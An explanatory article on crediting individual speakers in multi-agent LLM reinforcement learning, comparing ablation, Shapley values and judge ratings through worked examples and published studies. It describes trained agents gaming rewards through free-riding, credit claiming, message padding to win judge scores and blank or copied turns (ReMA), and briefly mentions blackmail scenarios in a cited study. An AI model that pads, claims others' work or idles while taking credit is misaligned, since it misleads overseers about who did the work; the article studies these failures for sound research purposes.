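# Crediting individual speakers in multi-agent LLM reasoning: ablation, Shapley values and judge ratings as training rewards

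## Turning one team reward into a reward for each speaker

In multi-agent reasoning, several large language model agents work on one problem by exchanging messages. The agents may be different models, or one model given different instructions. Developers now train some of these teams by reinforcement learning. The team attempts many problems, a program scores each final answer, and the training procedure makes the behavior that led to good scores more likely. Each score is for the whole team, but the procedure has to update individual speakers. Deciding how much of the score each speaker should receive is called the multi-agent credit assignment problem. The problem is older than language models, and most of the rules now used to solve it come from work on distributed control and cooperative game theory.

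Suppose three agents must count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. Agent A writes that there are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, which leaves 30 numbers. Agent B replies that this subtracts the multiples of 10 twice, so 10 numbers must be added back. Agent C writes "as my analysis shows, we must restore the multiples of 10" and submits 40. A verifier, which automatically checks the final answer against a reference answer or tests, returns 1, and this single number is the team reward.

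The trainer has to turn the team's reward of 1 into a reward for each speaker. A supplied the method and a wrong total. B's correction made the answer right, but it depended on A's work. C submitted the answer, which somebody had to do, but added no mathematics and presented B's point as C's own. If all three receive the full 1, training encourages C's paraphrase as much as B's correction. Any other division needs a rule that can be applied to many thousands of dialogues that nobody reads.

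### From a score to an update

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and so to every message it might write given the text so far. Reinforcement learning calls this the agent's policy. A policy-gradient method lets the model write, then shifts its parameters in the direction that makes the same message more probable, by an amount proportional to the reward. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the update is the average over many runs of

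R × ∇ log π(message | text so far),

where R is the reward, π is the probability the model gave the message, and ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that raises it. The formula contains no account of why a run succeeded. A useless sentence in a winning run goes up with the rest, and only averaging over many runs separates it from a sentence that helped.

The averaging is slow because R varies for many reasons unrelated to the message. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline b, usually an estimate of the reward they would expect anyway. The difference, R − b, is called the advantage. Training makes the message more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the baseline must not depend on the action the agent took.

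Group-relative training, or GRPO (group relative policy optimization), takes its baseline from other attempts at the same problem. The trainer runs the problem G times, and run i gets the advantage

A_i = R_i − (R_1 + … + R_G) / G.

If two of eight runs succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the problem provides no training signal. Many implementations also divide each advantage by the spread of the group's rewards. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, stresses that every token in a run receives the same advantage. In a dialogue, that includes the tokens of all the speakers. GRPO is nonetheless the default in most of the multi-agent papers that Zhang collected in another survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration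 Traces* (2026). Comparing whole runs can show that one dialogue went better than the others in its group, but not whose message made the difference.

### Shared reward

Under shared reward, the trainer gives every agent the team reward unchanged. The advantage is that no agent can raise its own reward without raising the team's. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who studied large collections of learning agents at NASA from the late 1990s, called rewards with this property "factored".

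A shared reward is noisy because, as Tumer and Wolpert argue in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, everyone else's actions dilute an agent's effect on the score, more so as the team grows. They tested this on 100 simple learners, each deciding whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set whose average error had to be as close to zero as possible. Learners given the shared reward had trouble learning at all. Learners did best when each received the team's score minus the score expected if that learner had taken its average action.

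Dividing a team reward can work worse than sharing it equally. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, trained pairs of agents on Overcooked, a kitchen game. In one layout, a counter separates the two chefs, so one has to pass ingredients across for the other to cook. The game's built-in bonuses reward steps such as putting an ingredient into the pot, and they go to whichever chef performs the step. The pair learned to cooperate when these bonuses were split equally, but not when they went only to the chef who performed the step. These agents were small networks playing a game, which is quite different from language models in a discussion. Still, agent C in the dialogue above is in roughly the same position as the chef at the pot, and a rule that rewards whoever submits the answer would repeat the mistake.

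### Removal credit

The most direct way to isolate a contribution is to take it away. Removal credit is the team reward minus the reward obtained when one speaker or message is deleted:

removal credit of B = R(everyone) − R(everyone except B).

Recent papers also call it leave-one-out credit or agent ablation. It derives from the difference reward, which Wolpert and Tumer described in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999) as "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as if he had never been born. Their procedure clamps an agent's variables to a fixed value, such as zero, and scores the world again without working out how the rest of the system would have reacted. They considered this a strength because the designer then doesn't need a model of the system's dynamics.

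In dialogues, the choice between a frozen transcript and a re-run can change a speaker's credit. A frozen transcript deletes one message and keeps later messages unchanged, while a re-run regenerates everything after the changed message. If B's correction is deleted from a frozen transcript, C's message still contains both the correction and the answer 40, so B's removal credit is zero. In a re-run, C has only A's wrong total to work from and may or may not notice the error.

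In the original theory, Wolpert and Tumer proved that their reward is factored when the clamp covers everything the agent's action could influence. For an early speaker in a dialogue, that includes every later message. A frozen transcript leaves those messages in place, so the guarantee does not apply.

### Replacement credit

Removal credit compares a message with silence, while replacement credit compares it with what the same agent might otherwise have written. Replacement credit is the reward that follows the message minus the average reward that follows other messages the agent could have produced at that point. The two can differ a good deal. If B catches double counting nearly every time, a re-run without B may fail, making B's removal credit large, but B's replacement credit will be close to zero because the alternative messages would have caught the error too. This near-zero credit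 is a reasonable training signal because B already catches the error and has little left to learn here, though it seems unfair as a measure of B's importance.

Tumer and Wolpert had a version of this as well, which they named "aristocrat utility"; it is the reward that did best in their experiment with the faulty devices. The method that made the idea standard in deep reinforcement learning is COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which appeared as a preprint in 2017 and at a conference in 2018. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, had two complaints about difference rewards. The designer has to choose a default action, which is often hard, and each agent needs its own extra simulation. COMA avoids both by training a critic, a network Q that predicts the team's eventual reward from the situation s and the actions u of all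 the agents. The advantage of one agent is then

A = Q(s, u) − Σ π(u′) Q(s, u with this agent's action changed to u′).

The sum runs over every action u′ open to the agent, weighted by the probability that the agent's policy gives u′, while the other agents' actions stay fixed. One pass through the critic predicts the value of each of the agent's actions, so the comparison needs no further play. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with one agent per unit. It performed better on average than the other methods of its type that they tried.

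### The Shapley value

Both rules so far change one speaker and hold the rest of the team constant, which gives too little credit to speakers who duplicate each other. If two agents would each have caught the double counting, removing either one leaves the team's reward unchanged, so both receive zero even though the team needed one of them. The standard remedy, from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on the value of cooperative games, is to also measure what each speaker adds to smaller teams.

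Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, restated the definition in a form that is easy to calculate with. Put the players in a random order, with all orders equally likely. A player's value is the expected amount by which that player raises the worth of the group already assembled:

φ_i = E[ v(P_i ∪ {i}) − v(P_i) ].

Here v(S) is the reward that the group S can obtain without the others, and P_i is the set of players who come before i. We can count the orders to rewrite this as a weighted sum over all groups S that exclude i, each with weight |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!, where n is the team size.

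Three properties of the Shapley value matter for what follows. Symmetry means that two speakers who would add the same amount to every group receive the same credit. The dummy property means that a speaker who adds nothing to any group receives nothing. Efficiency means that the credits add up to what the whole team earned beyond the reward of an empty team. The Shapley value is the only formula that has these three properties and also makes the credits for two games played together equal the sum of the credits for each. Shapley gives the example of a glove market in which two people each own a right glove, a third owns a left glove, and only a pair is worth a dollar. The left glove's owner gets two-thirds of the dollar and the others get one-sixth each, whereas removal credit would give those two nothing.

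Computing exact Shapley values requires the team's reward for every possible group of speakers. A team of n has 2^n groups, which means eight for three speakers and 1,024 for ten, so practical methods use a sample of them. Unlike in a glove market, it is also unclear what v(S) means when S contains only some of the speakers in a conversation. C's message responds to B's, so the team's reward with A and C but without B depends on whether C's original message is kept or C writes a new one.

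### Judge ratings

A judge rating is a score for one speaker or message given by a model that reads the dialogue. The judge may be an outside model, a teammate or the speaker itself. Zhang, in the credit-assignment survey, describes this as the one family of methods with no direct forerunner in classical reinforcement learning, where a critic was a network that output numbers and could not read an argument. A judge needs no extra runs of the team, and it can in principle detect that what C called "my analysis" was B's work.

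A judge model gives an opinion about a contribution, while the counterfactual rules try to measure it. Zhang classifies judge scores as proxies until someone calibrates them against what happens when the message actually changes. A model that scores its own steps may also rate them too highly.

### Free-riding, grandstanding and credit claiming

A speaker free-rides when it contributes little but receives the reward that others earn. In the dialogue, a free-riding agent would write "I agree with the above" and receive a reward of 1 whenever its partners succeed. Classical work calls this the lazy-agent problem, and Zhang's survey of agent teams lists it as the characteristic failure of shared reward.

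Grandstanding is writing messages that look valuable or draw attention without improving the answer, such as a confident recap or a long series of checks on steps that nobody doubted. The same survey describes a common form called "communication padding", in which policies learn to write longer messages because a judge scores each message.

Credit claiming is repeating or relabelling another speaker's insight so that the reward for it goes to the repeater instead of the original speaker. Repetition alone isn't credit claiming, because the agent that writes the final answer usually has to restate what others found, and that can be useful work.

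These definitions describe behavior and don't require an intention to cheat. A policy-gradient update makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable, so if a rule gives empty agreement or relabelling a positive advantage, training will produce more of it.

### What changes when the actions are messages

COMA can sum over alternative actions because a StarCraft unit has few possible moves. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^1000 possible 200-token messages, so no critic can have an output for each. The average in replacement credit therefore has to be estimated from a sample of alternatives, as Foerster and colleagues had already suggested for continuous actions.

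Text does make it easier to test what would have happened if one action had been different. Difference rewards needed a simulator that could replay the world with that change, and for many physical systems nobody has one. The state of a dialogue is mostly its transcript, so a trainer can cut the transcript at B's turn, insert a different message, and let the same models continue from there, though this requires extra generation.

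Zhang warns in a survey of credit assignment that replaying a transcript through a model does not perfectly restore its internal state, and recommends repeating nominally identical branches to measure how much the results vary on their own. Where agents use tools, the transcript may also omit things that mattered, such as the contents of a web page that has since changed. Zhang gives a small formal example in which a hidden variable determines the action, and the log of text, actions and rewards is equally consistent with the action having helped or hurt. Even with a perfect replay, the measured credit depends on what replaced the message and which later messages the models regenerated, so two papers that report "counterfactual credit" may have measured different things.

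Few papers so far study credit assignment among multiple agents. Zhang's snapshot of July 31, 2026 contains 69 papers published since January 2024, including 56 on core credit-assignment methods. Of those 56, 21 concern a single model's reasoning, 31 concern agents that use tools or act over many turns (or mix the two settings), and 4 are multi-agent. Two more multi-agent papers are among the 13 that Zhang treats as adjacent. The search was not exhaustive, and the categories depend on judgement. For example, the four exclude C3, a counterfactual method that can assign credit to either a turn or a whole agent. Such methods are also rare in Zhang's survey of agent teams, which runs to May 4, 2026. Of its 84 entries, two attach a training signal to individual messages, and only C3 estimates what would have happened had the message been different.

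## A three-speaker dialogue worked by hand

The following dialogue and its round-number success rates are invented for illustration. Three agents discuss how many matches a knockout tournament with 137 players needs. The Finder points out that every match eliminates exactly one player, so it is enough to count the losers. The Repeater writes "my idea is to count eliminations, since each match produces one", and the Agreer writes that this sounds right. A fixed model, which training does not change, then reads the discussion and submits an answer.

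The fixed model answers correctly with probability 0.8 if the insight appears anywhere in the text it reads, no matter who states it or how often, and with probability 0.2 otherwise. Each team reward is 0 or 1, but the trainer can estimate these probabilities by averaging over many answers from the fixed model, so the calculations here use the probabilities. The probability of success rises from 0.2 without the speakers to 0.8 with them, so there is a gain of 0.6 to divide among them.

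### Deleting messages from a frozen transcript

To get removal credits from the frozen transcript, the trainer has the fixed model answer again without each message in turn. If the Finder's message goes, the Repeater's still contains the insight. If the Repeater's goes, the Finder's does. The Agreer's message never contained it. So:

- Finder: 0.8 − 0.8 = 0
- Repeater: 0.8 − 0.8 = 0
- Agreer: 0.8 − 0.8 = 0

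The Finder gets zero because somebody copied it, and the Agreer gets zero because it wrote nothing of use, but the credits are identical.

To compute the Shapley value, the trainer needs the success rates of all eight groups. The right-hand column is for the re-run described later.

| Speakers present | Success, frozen transcript | Success, re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Finder | 0.8 | 0.8 |
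| Repeater | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Agreer | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Finder and Repeater | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Finder and Agreer | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Repeater and Agreer | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| All three | 0.8 | 0.8 |

We now add the speakers one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and record how much each one adds. On the frozen transcript, whichever of the Finder and the Repeater joins first adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the other adds nothing.

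| Order of joining | Finder adds | Repeater adds | Agreer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder, Repeater, Agreer | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Finder, Agreer, Repeater | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreer, Finder, Repeater | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeater, Finder, Agreer | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Repeater, Agreer, Finder | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Agreer, Repeater, Finder | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The Shapley value recovers the 0.6 that removal credit lost, but gives half of it to the Repeater. This happens because the Repeater joins before the Finder in three of the six orders, although in the actual dialogue it had nothing to say until the Finder had spoken.

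Duplicates receive equal shares because the Shapley value is symmetric. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) consider three agents that produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Each agent's removal credit is 14 − 14 = 0, and each agent's Shapley value is 14/3. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves a similar result for a model's repeated attempts at one problem, where attempts that follow the same line of reasoning receive equal Shapley credit. An equal split seems fair when the duplicates arose independently, but a copy in a dialogue exists because of the original, and the frozen column of the table does not record that.

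Training depends on how an agent's credit changes with what it writes. Suppose the Finder finds the insight in some dialogues and misses it in others. When it misses, the Repeater has nothing to copy, and success is 0.2 with or without the Finder's message. Removal credit on the frozen transcript is then 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 after a find and 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 after a miss, so training does not reward the Finder for finding the insight. The subtracted term acts as a baseline, but it changes with the agent's own action, which a baseline must not do. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) turns this condition into a general theorem.

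On the same transcript, the Shapley value does give the Finder credit for the insight, but only 0.3, and it gives the Repeater the same amount for copying it. If the Repeater had merely agreed, the Finder would have received the full 0.6. Restating the insight therefore moves 0.3 from the Finder to the Repeater without changing the team's success. If the Agreer had restated it too, each of the three would have received 0.2, and an agent able to speak under several names could collect several of those shares.

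### Letting the others speak again

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for re-runs. The trainer replays the original transcript up to the removed agent's first turn. The remaining agents then generate new messages, while the removed agent contributes a fixed output, such as an empty message.

Assume for the moment that the Repeater can't find the insight by itself. Without the Finder it has nothing to copy, the fixed model never reads the insight, and success falls to 0.2. Removal credit becomes:

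- Finder: 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6
- Repeater: 0.8 − 0.8 = 0
- Agreer: 0.8 − 0.8 = 0

The Shapley values follow from the right-hand column of the first table, where success is 0.8 in the four groups that include the Finder and 0.2 in the other four. The Finder therefore adds 0.6 wherever it comes in the order and the other two speakers add nothing, so the averages are again 0.6, 0 and 0.

Yang and colleagues argue that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no Shapley credit. Their argument holds for this re-run but not for the frozen transcript, where duplication earned half the gain. Even in a re-run it depends on what the Repeater could have done alone. Let p be the probability that the Repeater finds the insight when the Finder is absent. Success without the Finder is then 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, and the Finder's removal credit is

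0.8 − (0.2 + 0.6p) = 0.6(1 − p).

In the Shapley calculation, the Finder adds 0.6 in the half of the orders where it comes before the Repeater and 0.6(1 − p) in the other half, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.6 − 0.3p. The Repeater gets the remaining 0.3p. If p is one half, the Shapley values are 0.45 and 0.15, whereas removal credit is 0.3 for the Finder and zero for the Repeater. If p is 1, all the credits equal those of the frozen transcript.

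So a capable Repeater also receives Shapley credit in a re-run, but not for copying. The 0.3p reflects what it would have written without the Finder, and is the same whether it copies the insight or just agrees. Training on that credit doesn't encourage copying, whereas on a frozen transcript, copying raises the Repeater's Shapley credit from 0 to 0.3.

The two counterfactuals differ in whether the removal comes early enough to change what the other speakers do. *Receiver-Specific Interventional Valuation of Semantic Atoms for Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent Communication* (Dehghani, Lübke and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for a roadside unit that sends observations to vehicles at an intersection. An experimenter can withhold an item before a vehicle acts or mask it in the records afterwards, and only withholding changes what the vehicle knew when it decided. Deleting the Finder's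 message from a frozen transcript is like masking, because the Repeater has already read it.

Researchers disagree about whether to regenerate later messages. Jiang and colleagues object that each re-run can change the rest of the conversation, which adds computation and random variation. In *The Trace Is the State*, the C3 paper, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) hold only the text before the changed message fixed and let everything after it diverge, because that divergence is the effect they want to measure. For training, Chen and colleagues seem to have the better argument, since a message earns much of its reward through what other agents do with it. The random variation is a real drawback, but more runs reduce it, whereas they would not change the zero that the Finder gets from a frozen transcript.

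Credit also depends on what the trainer puts in a removed agent's place. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat each way of removing an agent as a separate game with its own credits. They compared several on planning tasks in a Minecraft-based environment, where an orchestrator directed the other agents. On a scale where 1 means equal credit for every agent, credit scored 0.58 when they deleted agents and 0.93 when they swapped an agent's underlying model for another. Deletion concentrated credit on agents whose roles the others could not do without, such as the orchestrator, whereas swapping the model kept every role filled.

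### Two halves of one solution

The Finder and the Repeater are substitutes on the frozen transcript, because either message is enough. Speakers can also be complements, each of little use without the other. Suppose one speaker works out a formula and another works out the number to put into it. Success is 1.0 if the fixed model has both the formula and the number, and 0.2 otherwise. Neither speaker could have supplied the other's part, so a frozen transcript and a re-run give the same figures.

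Removing either speaker lowers success from 1.0 to 0.2, so each has a removal credit of 0.8. These credits sum to 1.6, twice the team's gain of 0.8. The Shapley value averages what each speaker adds over the two possible joining orders. The first to join adds 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 and the second adds 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, so each speaker gets (0 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.4.

Ben-Gal and Tong use a more extreme version of this pair, in which the agents are worth 0 separately and 1 together, to show that fixed numbers assigned to agents cannot always add up to the value of every group. Each agent's number would have to be 0, but the two numbers would have to sum to 1. The Shapley value of 0.4 in the example above is an average over two situations, and the speaker does not add 0.4 in either of them.

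The credits total 1.6 for a gain of 0.8. That would be a serious fault if they were money to be paid out, but it matters much less in training because, as Ben-Gal and Tong note, the signals need not add up to the team reward. If one agent supplies its half and the other does not, the team loses 0.8. The Shapley value pushes each agent in the same direction at half the strength.

The two relations can occur together. Suppose a third speaker copies the formula and the transcript is frozen. Success now requires the number and at least one statement of the formula. This is Shapley's glove market with a prize of 0.8 and the number as the single left glove. The speaker with the number gets 0.53, and the two with the formula get 0.13 each. The speaker who first stated the formula loses two-thirds of its credit to the copy, and about half of that loss goes to the speaker with the number, whose contribution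 did not change. If the dialogue is re-run instead, and the copier could not have found the formula alone, the credits return to 0.4 for each of the first two speakers and 0 for the copier.

*MaxShapley* (2025), a method for crediting the sources behind an AI-generated search answer, allows for both overlapping and complementary information. It splits the answer into key points, scores how well each source supports each point, and counts only the best support for a point. Sources that support the same point therefore compete for credit, and the contributions of sources that cover different points add up. The dependence in the example is stronger than this, because one half of the solution alone does nothing for the fixed model. A formula of this kind would still value each half on its own.

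Removal credits that add up to less than the total gain are a sign of overlap, and credits that add up to more are a sign of complements. In one of Jiang and colleagues' medical cases, three agents worked separately and a grader scored their combined output against a list of criteria. The exact Shapley values were 3, 11 and 0 points, and the removal credits were 0, 8 and 0. Overlap would produce exactly these figures if the first two agents both covered the same 6 points and the second covered 8 more. That explanation is simpler than the one in the paper, which presents the case as evidence that removal credit loses value even without redundancy, when credit depends on cooperation.

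Jiang and colleagues compared removal credit with the Shapley ranking of the agents on 50 medical questions and found only partial agreement, a rank correlation of 0.575. The correlation fell to zero when they gave every agent an identical clone. These agents did not read each other's work, so a re-run would not have helped.

### "Leave that part to me"

A speaker can also make itself hard to replace by stopping others from doing the work. Suppose a Claimer opens a discussion with "leave that part to me". Its two colleagues turn to other things, though either would have found the key insight. The Claimer states the insight later. The chance of success is again 0.8 with the insight and 0.2 without it.

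If the trainer deletes the Claimer's messages from the frozen transcript, the insight is lost because the colleagues never wrote it down. The Claimer's removal credit is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the trainer instead re-runs the discussion from the Claimer's first turn without the Claimer, nobody has reserved the part, so a colleague solves it and success stays at 0.8. This makes the Claimer's removal credit 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. The Claimer's Shapley value in the re-run is 0.2, the same as each colleague's, because any one of the three could have supplied the insight alone.

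The re-run has to start before the Claimer's announcement. If the trainer deletes only the later message with the insight, the announcement remains in the transcript, the colleagues may go on waiting, and the deleted message earns up to 0.6. That credit is reasonable for the message, because the Claimer ought to deliver the part it reserved. The announcement on its own earns 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. But a trainer who computes one credit for the whole agent from the frozen transcript, and applies it to everything the agent wrote, reinforces the announcement with the full 0.6.

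A speaker can have a good reason to reserve part of the work, since announcing it can save the team from solving the same thing three times. The re-run gives no credit for this because the team reward counts only correct answers. If the reward also penalized longer discussions, the announcement could earn credit.

The same difficulty arises in work on the reasoning of single models. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures a sentence's influence partly by regenerating everything after it, and partly by blocking later text from attending to it, which isolates its direct effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that when they removed a sentence and regenerated the rest, the model often wrote the same idea again later. They therefore counted how many interventions it took to keep the idea out, and measured the effect on the outcome once it was gone. In scenarios where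 a model might resort to blackmail, planning statements were hard to remove, but removing them completely had large effects. In the three-speaker dialogue, keeping the Claimer's insight out altogether would lower the team's score by 0.6, but removing only the Claimer would not lower it, because the insight did not have to come from the Claimer.

### What zero credit does to a free-rider

The Agreer receives zero credit from both removal and the Shapley value, on the frozen transcript and in the re-run. Because the update is proportional to the credit, zero credit leaves the policy unchanged rather than penalizing it, so an agent that always agrees will keep agreeing. Yang and colleagues write that Shapley allocation leaves no room for free-riding, which is true only in the sense that the Agreer receives no credit.

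In this case, shared reward has the same average effect on the Agreer as zero credit. With a baseline of 0.8, the Agreer's advantage is 0.2 in the 80% of dialogues that succeed and −0.8 in the 20% that fail, so it averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Zero credit has the benefit of removing the random pushes up and down from individual dialogues.

A flat penalty for speaking would not help either. If the Agreer loses 0.1 whatever it writes, the updates cancel on average, because the probabilities of its possible messages must add up to one and so cannot all fall. The penalty has to apply to empty agreement and leave some alternative unpenalized, such as silence or a useful check.

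Replacement credit can go below zero, but it gives no training signal when all the sampled messages are equally empty. Suppose the trainer samples four messages the Agreer could write at its turn and, as C3 does, compares the success rate after each with the average after the other three. If all four are versions of "sounds right", each leads to a success rate of 0.8 and gets a credit of 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. In practice the trainer estimates these rates from a few right or wrong answers, so individual credits will differ from zero, but only by chance.

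If one of the four messages is instead a check that catches arithmetic slips and raises success to 0.9, its credit is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. For each empty message, the average of the others is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.833, so its credit is 0.8 − 0.833 = −0.033. Training now favors the check over agreement.

Removal credit from a re-run would be 0.1 for the check and 0 for the agreements. It ranks the four messages in the same order, and Chen and colleagues show that this holds in general, because deleting the agent shifts the credit of every alternative at that turn by the same amount. Removal credit therefore also makes agreement less likely, even though agreement never gets negative credit, because raising the probability of the check lowers that of agreement. Both rules need the agent to write something useful occasionally, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.

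### What a judge would need to see

Judge ratings can't be calculated from the success rates because they depend on which parts of the dialogue the judge reads and what it is instructed to reward.

A judge that reads one message at a time can't tell that the Repeater's idea came from the Finder, and may rate the copy higher if it is better phrased. Showing the judge the whole transcript, in order and with the speakers' names, makes the copying visible. The judge's instructions then affect whether the copying counts against the Repeater. A judge told to reward correct and clear reasoning could still rate both messages highly, while one told to reward new contributions has a reason to rate the Repeater lower. But the second instruction may also lower the rating of an agent whose job is to combine what others found into a final answer.

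The same applies to the Agreer, which a judge may favor if it rewards cooperation but should not if it rewards added content. Ratings have an advantage here over removal credit and the Shapley value, because the designer can instruct the judge to give empty agreement a negative score even when removing the message would make no difference. The designer would have to decide when agreement is empty, since confirmation from an agent that has checked the argument can look much the same.

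Jiang and colleagues use the model that reads the dialogue only to break the transcript into statements and record which earlier statements each one draws on. They then apply the Shapley formula to those records to divide the credit, without re-running the dialogue. In their example, one agent supplies evidence, a second rewrites it, and a third draws the conclusion from the original evidence. The first and third agents each get half the credit, and the second gets none.

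This tracing would give the Repeater zero and the Finder 0.6, but only if the model identifies the Repeater's statement as a copy. If the model treats it as an independent idea, the Shapley values return to 0.3 each. They are also 0.3 each if the model traces the answer only through the Repeater's version, since both speakers then appear necessary. Jiang and colleagues assume that such sources are identifiable, but they do not claim that a transcript has a single correct tracing. In one of their medical cases, two agents named the same skin infection. The model gave the first agent all the credit and rejected the second agent's statement because it presented the diagnosis as definite, while the grading criterion used the words "may indicate".

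The Claimer is harder for any judge to rate, because the transcript contains its promise and its correct solution but not what the other speakers would have done otherwise. The judge would have to guess, and Lu and colleagues found that model judges do not reliably predict how a team would perform without one of its agents.

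## A reasoning pair in which one agent stops contributing

The Agreer is an invented free-rider, but researchers have seen a trained agent become much like it. This happened in ReMA (Reinforced Meta-thinking Agents), a system in which two agents take turns to solve a mathematics problem. Wan, Li and colleagues (2025) had one agent plan and check, which they call meta-thinking, and the other carry out the reasoning.

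In the multi-turn version, both agents share the same weights and differ only in their instructions. The meta-thinking agent decides when to stop, and the reasoning agent then submits the answer. A run earns a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and the meta-thinking agent closed the discussion properly. Training uses GRPO with 16 attempts per problem, so every turn by either agent receives the run's advantage.

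In one configuration, accuracy on the training problems rose from about 55% to 70%, and scores on seven test sets rose by about 5% on average. But Wan and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on their limits on the number and length of turns. Under some settings, the model repeated itself at great length within a turn or gave empty responses after a few turns.

### Blank turns and copied turns

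Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* that ReMA's reasoning agent often left its turn blank, or summarized or copied what the meta-thinking agent had just written.

One example from Zhang and colleagues asks for the number of ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The meta-thinking agent noticed the two Ls but not the two Es, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent wrote nothing until the meta-thinking agent closed the discussion, then submitted 2,520. The correct answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. When Zhang and colleagues trained a pair with their own method, Dr. MAMR (Multi-Agent Meta-Reasoning Done Right), the meta-thinking agent asked which letters repeat, and the reasoning agent found both pairs.

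The blank turn in the first dialogue occurred partly because the planner had already worked out an answer. The simpler version of ReMA, in which each agent speaks once, discourages this by penalizing the meta-thinking agent if its plan contains an answer in the format reserved for final answers. That check would miss the ELLIPSE plan because it gives its answer, 2,520, in ordinary text.

The roles also shifted when Wan and colleagues rewarded the meta-thinking agent for agreement among the reasoning agent's answers, whether or not those answers were correct. The meta-thinking agent then often put the final answer in its plan, and the reasoning agent began checking it, using one stock phrase about verification 30 times as often. When they trained a pair of very small models, with 1 billion parameters each, the meta-thinking agent settled on an empty plan, probably because this was the easiest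 way to avoid formatting penalties.

### How Zhang and colleagues measured idleness

Zhang and colleagues measured a turn's influence by adapting a test from *Thought Anchors* that blocks attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier text. They compared the model's predictions for the next turn with and without the block, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. A small divergence means the turn had little effect on the next one.

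This is close to removal credit on a frozen transcript, except that the outcome is the next turn's predictions instead of the team reward. Because it covers only the next turn, it treats copies differently than the three-speaker calculation does. If the reasoning agent copies a plan, blocking the plan makes the copy much harder to predict, so the plan has a large influence. Blocking the copy should matter little, because the next turn can still draw on the plan.

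Before training, both agents had substantial influence. In the pair trained with ReMA, the reasoning agent had much less than the meta-thinking agent. A prompt that told the reasoning agent never to write trivial turns, and the meta-thinking agent to leave the final calculation alone, narrowed the gap without closing it. The paper gives these scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

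| Configuration | MATH500 score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair | 75.0 | 375 |
| ReMA | 74.4 | 372 |
| ReMA with the prompt against trivial turns | 75.6 | 378 |
| Fourth configuration, probably Dr. MAMR | 78.4 | 392 |

Zhang and colleagues describe only the first three configurations in their text. The fourth is almost certainly Dr. MAMR, whose score of 78.6 in their main results differs from the fourth configuration's score by one problem.

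The first two scores, 75.0 and 74.4, are weak evidence that idleness hurts performance. They differ by 0.6 points, or three of the 500 problems, while the sampling error of each score is about 1.9 points. They also may not come from dialogues with many turns. Wan and colleagues had already published 75.0 for a single prompted model and 74.4 for the version of ReMA with one turn each. On the other six benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues' scores for the untrained pair also match those of the single model exactly. They probably reused the earlier numbers, in which case the fall from 75.0 to 74.4 has no bearing on blank turns. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, ReMA scores higher than the untrained pair in Zhang and colleagues' table, 51.97 to 50.24.

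The influence measurements are better evidence. During ReMA's training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew. Part of the fall may be due to a general breakdown in training, since ReMA's reward on the training problems also dropped to zero after about 150 steps.

### Dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues blame a detail of ReMA's training objective. To stop long dialogues from dominating the update, ReMA divides each turn's contribution by T, the number of turns in the run. Leaving aside limits on the size of each update, the push on a turn is

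(A / T) × (the direction that makes the turn more probable),

where A is the run's advantage. Their theorem compares two runs that share a beginning and earn the same reward. The shorter run produces the larger update at a given turn, unless the longer run's update was already larger before the division by at least the ratio of their lengths.

Suppose the meta-thinking agent has written a plan. In one run, the reasoning agent replies with a blank turn and the dialogue ends after 2 turns. In another, it works through a step and the dialogue takes 6 turns. Both answers are correct and both runs have an advantage of 0.5. Dividing the advantage by the number of turns gives 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 for the blank turn and 0.5 / 6 = 0.083 for the working turn, so training reinforces the blank turn three times as strongly.

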